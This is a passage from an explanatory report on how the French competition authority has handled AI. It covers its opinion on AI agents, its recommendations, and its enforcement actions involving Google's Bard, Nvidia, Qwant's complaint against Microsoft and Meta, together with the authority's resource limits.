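The risk to publishers is more immediate. Users often get answers about the news from agents without opening the article, and agents supply less than 1% of news sites' traffic, compared with about 20% from Google's search and news services. If publishers lose advertising and subscriptions as a result, they may eventually produce less of the good reporting that agents draw on.

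An agent also determines which products a customer sees. It usually shows only a few, whereas a search engine's first page has ten links. Shops complained that they did not understand how agents choose these products. One agent developer argued that agents give small shops an equal chance because they match products to what the customer has asked for. The Autorité accepted that both customers and shops could benefit, but thought this depended on agents using clear, objective and non-discriminatory criteria. Otherwise, a developer could favour its own services or those of its partners.

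Developers also told the Autorité that advertising could not influence their chatbots' answers because a separate system displays it. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026. The Autorité said it had found no equivalent assurances about commercial partnerships, which could affect a recommendation without any visible advertisement.

Retailers objected to calling agents "platforms" as long as the shop keeps its relationship with the customer, and preferred the term "intermediation". The Autorité kept "platformisation" for the general trend, but quoted respondents who thought the change was still incomplete. The disagreement matters little for now, because most of the risks arise as soon as an agent controls what customers see.

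A more distant risk is algorithmic collusion, which could arise if AI agents one day negotiate prices. Companies raised this possibility in the consultation, and the Autorité had already studied the subject with its German counterpart.

### What the Autorité recommended for agents

The Autorité did not propose a new French law in any of its six recommendations. Most respondents wanted stable rules, and legislation would have difficulty keeping up with the technology. The Autorité therefore asked public bodies to apply existing law fully and to try guidelines first if something new is needed. In its view, any new legislation should come from the EU.

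For competition authorities, it identified three things to watch:

- stakes and partnerships between large digital companies and competing agent developers
- whether users can really choose an agent other than the one built into a product
- how agents select and rank what they recommend

The most specific proposal, which develops the one from 2024, is that the Commission consider designating the cloud marketplaces for AI models as "core platform services", the category of services that the DMA regulates. If it did, it would also have to make sure that developers have access to these marketplaces and fair visibility on them. By July 2026 the Commission had not designated any AI service as a core platform service. Berkani had told the deputies that digital markets are often too international for a national authority to handle alone, and that his department lacked the staff to make full use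 of its new DMA powers.

The Autorité also asked consumer and digital regulators to work together more closely, test agents themselves, and help users, especially young people, compare them. It urged companies to let users take their data to another agent, although the companies with the most users have the least reason to make leaving easy. It also urged companies to give outside agents proper access to their services and to develop shopping protocols openly so that no dominant company controls them.

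The Autorité de la concurrence added that the opinion does not prejudge future enforcement action and that its staff will continue to monitor the risks closely.

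## Have the priorities led to enforcement against AI-related practices?

By early December 2026, the Autorité had not found any AI practice to be an abuse of a dominant position. It had fined Google €250 million in a case that partly concerned the training of an AI model, and rejected a complaint against Microsoft that included a claim about AI. Its investigation of the chipmaker Nvidia was still open after more than three years. The February 2024 roadmap cannot have caused the Google and Nvidia cases, because both began in 2023.

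### Google and the press

A French law of 24 July 2019 gave press publishers and news agencies a "related right", meaning a right to payment when online services reuse their content. Publishers complained about Google's response to the law that November. The Autorité ordered Google in April 2020 to negotiate in good faith, and fined it €500 million in July 2021 for disobeying that order. It closed the original case in June 2022 by accepting seven commitments from Google, which an independent trustee began to monitor.

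In the Autorité de la concurrence's *Decision 24-D-03 of 15 March 2024* (2024), the Board found that Google had broken four of its seven commitments, as well as its duty to cooperate with the trustee. Most of the breaches concerned payment to publishers. Google gave publishers opaque explanations of its offers, played down the revenue that their content brought in indirectly, and refused to pay for headlines. That refusal could cost publishers a good deal, since results showing only a headline made up between 20% and 30% of press content displays on Google News in September 2022. Google also paid nothing to publications below a minimum threshold, according to the Autorité's press release on the fine, *Related rights*.

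Two of the broken commitments also involved the chatbot Bard, which Google launched in France in July 2023. Google admitted that it had trained the underlying model, PaLM 2, partly on content from publishers' sites. When a user asked a question, Bard also queried Google Search and used the results in its answer, a step known as grounding. Google told neither the publishers nor the Autorité about these uses. It was already collecting the training data while it discussed the commitments with the Autorité. The Board held that Google's failure to disclose these uses broke its promise of transparency, since publishers could not know precisely how Google was using their content.

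Publishers also had no practical way to refuse the use of their content in Bard. Until 28 September 2023, a publisher could keep its pages out of Bard only by blocking Google's crawler, the program that reads websites. That would also have removed its articles from Google Search, and the publisher was trying to negotiate payment for their display there. Google had promised to keep those negotiations separate from its other dealings with publishers. On 28 September, it introduced Google-Extended, an instruction that blocks the use of a site for AI without affecting search. The instruction could not remove content from a model that Google had already trained. In October 2023, investigators also found that Bard was still summarising news from two sites of the broadcaster TF1 that had used Google-Extended.

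The Board did not rule that training a model on press articles is an abuse of dominance. When the Autorité accepts commitments, it closes a case without deciding whether the company broke competition law. To punish a breach later, it compares the company's conduct with its commitments and does not have to prove dominance and abuse. The Board said it was not yet settled whether related rights cover an AI service's use of press articles, and it left the question open. MediaLaws' legal commentary *Google vs publishers* also stresses how limited the examination of Bard was. A developer that had made no such commitments could have trained a model in the same way without breaching anything this decision enforces.

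Google settled without admitting culpability. It agreed not to contest the breaches and accepted a fine within a range set beforehand. It also offered corrective measures, mainly on how it calculates payments and what it tells publishers. Because Google did not contest the facts, the Board only had to describe them, and no one argued against its reasoning on Bard.

The commitments still bind Google until mid-2027, and the Autorité can renew them once for another five years. It has said it will watch how Google collects press content for Gemini and its other AI services.

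The Autorité's most recent urgent order against a digital company also concerned related rights. On 8 July 2026 it ordered Meta to resume negotiations with two press organisations and to give them the information they needed within 15 days. Meta had paid their members nothing for these rights since early 2025. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Related rights* press release on Meta mentions no AI practice. Meta appealed, and on 29 October the Paris Court of Appeal upheld in full the order concerning one of the two organisations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Competition authority investigation into Meta over alleged abuse of dominant position* (2026). The Autorité can therefore act quickly against a large platform, at least where it has evidence that the company is likely dominant and that the harm is serious and immediate.

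### Nvidia

The graphics card case is the closest the Autorité has come to accusing a company over the supply of AI. The Autorité did not name the company it raided in September 2023, but Nvidia confirmed the investigation in a regulatory filing, according to Clarke in *Nvidia set to be charged under French competition law*.

In early July 2024, Reuters reported that the Autorité was about to send Nvidia a statement of objections, or formal charges, which would have made it the first authority to act against the company. The story, which ran in the South China Morning Post as *Nvidia to face antitrust charges in France*, cited unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter. Two weeks later, Cœuré confirmed that Nvidia was under investigation. He told Reuters that it would face charges "if the investigation is fruitful", according to The Decoder's *Nvidia faces potential antitrust charges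 in France over alleged anti-competitive practices* (2024). heise online's *AI* treated this as the launch of an investigation, but the raid had taken place ten months earlier.

No public charge followed. On 9 July 2026, two years after the first reports, Berkani told journalists, "We are nearing the end of the investigation." Reuters' *French competition authority's Nvidia probe nearing end* reports that his services then had to choose between closing the case and issuing a statement of objections. The Autorité presented its annual report the same day, but neither the press release nor the 2025-2026 roadmap mentions the case.

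The Next Web's *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* estimates that the stage after a formal accusation often takes a year or more, so a ruling before late 2027 looks unlikely. If the Board found an abuse, it could fine Nvidia up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, or billions of dollars. By comparison, the Autorité's fines against all companies have averaged €656 million a year since 2010. The case could also end in commitments or a finding of no infringement.

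The Autorité seems to have announced neither charges nor closure in its Nvidia investigation by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that it has not brought charges, because it publishes only some of its statements of objections, as the Reuters story in the Lincoln Daily News noted. For example, the Autorité de la concurrence's *Fabrication et distribution de logiciels et matériels SESAM Vitale en milieu officinal* (2026) announced that on 3 December 2026 the General Rapporteur accused companies of anticompetitive agreements over the software and equipment that pharmacies use to read health insurance cards. Nvidia disclosed the investigation to its shareholders, so it would probably disclose formal charges too.

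The Next Web identifies two main concerns. One is developers' dependence on Nvidia's CUDA software, which the Autorité had described in its generative AI opinion. The other is Nvidia's investment in companies that rent out its chips, such as the cloud provider CoreWeave. Most estimates give Nvidia well over 70% of sales of processors designed for AI. Dominance should therefore be easier to prove than in the cloud sector, where three companies share most of the market.

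Abuse may be the harder part to prove. Developers may depend on CUDA simply because it is good, and competition law allows a company to win customers that way. Investigators would have to show that Nvidia used its position improperly, for example by giving scarce chips first to cloud companies in which it held a stake. Nvidia has said that it complies with the rules and competes on the merits of its technology.

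### Qwant's complaint against Microsoft

The 2025-2026 roadmap also mentioned a pending request for interim measures in the search engine sector. The French search engine Qwant had filed the request in November 2024, according to *Latham Secures Major Victory for Microsoft Against Qwant* (2025), an announcement by Microsoft's lawyers, Latham & Watkins. The Autorité rejected both the request and the underlying complaint on 27 November 2025.

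Few companies can produce search results for the whole web. Other search engines buy results and advertisements from a supplier and show them under their own name, which is called syndication. Qwant has relied partly on Microsoft's Bing since 2016. It accused Microsoft of imposing exclusivity, tying ordinary search results to paid ones, discriminating in access to advertising, and restricting Qwant's ability to develop an AI model.

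The Autorité de la concurrence's *Search syndication and online advertising sectors* explains that the complaint failed because Qwant had not shown that Microsoft was dominant in syndication. Google's strength weighed against a finding of dominance, because Google supplies the same service and, in the European Commission's view, is "ultra-dominant" in the search advertising that funds the whole business.

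Qwant had also argued that it depended economically on Microsoft, and French law prohibits the abuse of such dependence even by a company that is not dominant. Microsoft's results accounted for a significant part of Qwant's revenue, but the Autorité concluded that Qwant had alternatives. Qwant had some search technology of its own, was allowed to develop more under its contract with Microsoft, and in June 2025 had launched a competing syndication service with another search engine, Ecosia.

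The Autorité dismissed the AI claim, like the others, for lack of evidence. It did not decide whether a dominant supplier of search results may stop a customer from using them to build an AI model. The question could arise again, because AI developers also buy syndicated results to ground their models' answers, and Google and Bing are the two main suppliers.

Microsoft welcomed the decision. Qwant had said a month earlier that it expected to lose and would go to court or to other authorities, according to BNN Bloomberg's *French antitrust watchdog dismisses complaint filed against Microsoft* (2025).

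### The fines of 2025

The Autorité's other recent decisions show that it does punish digital companies. Two of the five fines it imposed in 2025 went to digital companies, and they made up about 41% of the total:

| Case | Conduct | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel suppliers in Corsica | Anticompetitive agreement | €187.49 million |
| Apple | Abuse of dominance in advertising for mobile apps on its devices | €150 million |
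| Engineering, technology consulting and IT companies | Agreements not to hire each other's staff | €29.5 million |
| Parfait group | Breach of commitments made to obtain approval of a merger | €7.6 million |
| Doctolib | Abuse of dominance in online medical appointments and consultations | €4.665 million |

The total of €379.3 million was well below the yearly average since 2010. None of the five cases concerned AI, but two set precedents that could matter for it. The Autorité de la concurrence punished Doctolib for buying its main competitor, the first time it had punished a dominant company for a "predatory acquisition". Julien Neto, Berkani's deputy for digital matters, told the parliamentary inquiry that competition law can be applied to such purchases after they have happened, as well as through merger control. The same approach could apply to a dominant technology company that bought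 a promising AI start-up, but not to a buyer that was large but not dominant.

The case on hiring concerned agreements, so its relevance is not limited to dominant companies. AI developers that agreed not to recruit each other's researchers would run the same risk.

The Investigation Services also sent Meta a statement of objections in 2025 over online advertising, according to the Autorité de la concurrence. The statement had no publicly known AI element either.

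### Why AI cases are difficult

Berkani told the Assemblée nationale on 5 May 2026 that he considered the legal tools for digital enforcement solid and that the main difficulty was resources. But his own account of dominance suggests the law is an obstacle too.

He said the power of the largest digital companies rarely comes from a single market. It builds up across many activities, as users attract more users, costs fall with scale, services improve with use, and customers find it hard to leave. These effects exist in other industries too, but together they can make a company very powerful without making it dominant in any one market that an investigator can define. Dominance is even harder to establish where three companies share most of a market, as in the cloud.

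Berkani pointed to two other instruments, the DMA and the French ban on abusing economic dependence, but neither has yet filled the gap for AI. The Commission had not designated any AI service under the DMA by July 2026, and Qwant's complaint shows that the test for dependence is hard to meet.

Geography also limits national enforcement, since in Berkani's view digital markets need at least a European response. The clearest recent action in Europe against an AI-related practice came from the European Commission. In December 2025 it opened an investigation into Meta's decision to shut rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp, and it sent Meta its objections in February 2026, according to European Interest's *Commission implements interim measures to ensure free access to WhatsApp*. In June it ordered Meta to restore free access while the investigation continued. Agence Europe's *Meta has five days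 to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform* reports the Commission's provisional finding that Meta had been dominant in consumer communication apps across the European Economic Area since at least January 2023.

The Commission used ordinary competition law and took about six months from opening the case to issuing an order. The case was easier than most because it involved one dominant company and one identifiable decision that excluded competitors. Competition law can therefore be applied to AI markets, though a national authority may not be the best placed to apply it. National authorities can still deal with global companies when they work together. In his November speech in Bonn, Cœuré gave the example of the French and German authorities' work on App Tracking Transparency, Apple's system for asking users to consent to tracking (Autorité de la concurrence).

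Berkani spent much of the hearing on staffing. The Autorité had lost five full-time posts in two years, the first such cut since its creation in 2009. Just over 120 investigation staff cover the whole economy, and the digital economy unit has four data scientists. The deputies asked whether the digital giants' resources, particularly for litigation, held back enforcement. He agreed and called the gap colossal.

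The Autorité's new DMA powers came with no extra staff, so it has not opened any investigations of its own under the regulation. It passes relevant information to the Commission instead. Berkani called such investigations a luxury the Autorité did not have the resources for. Neto added that European committee work on the DMA already takes up a lot of his colleagues' time.

Berkani also argued that cutting the budget is a false economy, because the state keeps the fines. The 2025 fines were more than 14 times the Autorité's yearly budget, although courts could still reduce them on appeal. This comparison supports his request for more staff, but it doesn't show that new staff would work on AI. Retail and the overseas territories also need investigators, and cases there may be easier to prove.

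### Do the opinions prepare cases or replace them?

Berkani and Cœuré both defend the Autorité's advisory work as useful in itself. In his September speech in Xi'an, Cœuré said that an independent opinion gives policymakers workable guidance and market participants greater clarity (Autorité de la concurrence). On this view, the opinion on AI agents shows companies which conduct might attract an investigation, and it means investigators already understand the market if they need to open a case.

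Cyrielle Chatelain, the deputy responsible for the inquiry's report, told Berkani that complaints about large digital suppliers seemed to lead nowhere. She cited Cigref, an association of large French users of digital services, which said it had approached the authorities in 2021 without tangible result. She also asked whether tolerating the power of these companies today would close off new sectors such as AI in advance. Berkani answered that authorities had always watched the companies and had punished them several times, though the companies had sometimes won on appeal. He argued that the persistence of some practices did not prove that the system was ineffective.

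Chatelain's criticism easily leads to the conclusion that the Autorité uses opinions as a substitute for enforcement, though she did not make that accusation herself. Opinions take up the same scarce staff as investigations but do not oblige any company to change its conduct. The Autorité finished its opinion on AI agents while the Nvidia case was in its third year.

The timing is mixed evidence on whether the priorities led to enforcement. The Autorité raided the graphics card sector less than three months after its cloud opinion, which had helped to prepare the case. No publicly known case has followed from the generative AI opinion in nearly two and a half years, but investigations can stay secret for a long time. The opinion on AI agents is too recent to judge.

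There is little evidence that the Autorité's opinions change companies' behaviour unless it brings a case. Berkani told the deputies that cloud providers had begun to change some practices, including the fees they charge customers who leave, but he said they were preparing for the Data Act, a binding EU law whose rules on these fees take effect in 2027. The SREN law also regulates the free cloud credits that the Autorité had identified as a risk for AI start-ups, but by May 2026 the government had not adopted the decree needed to apply that part.
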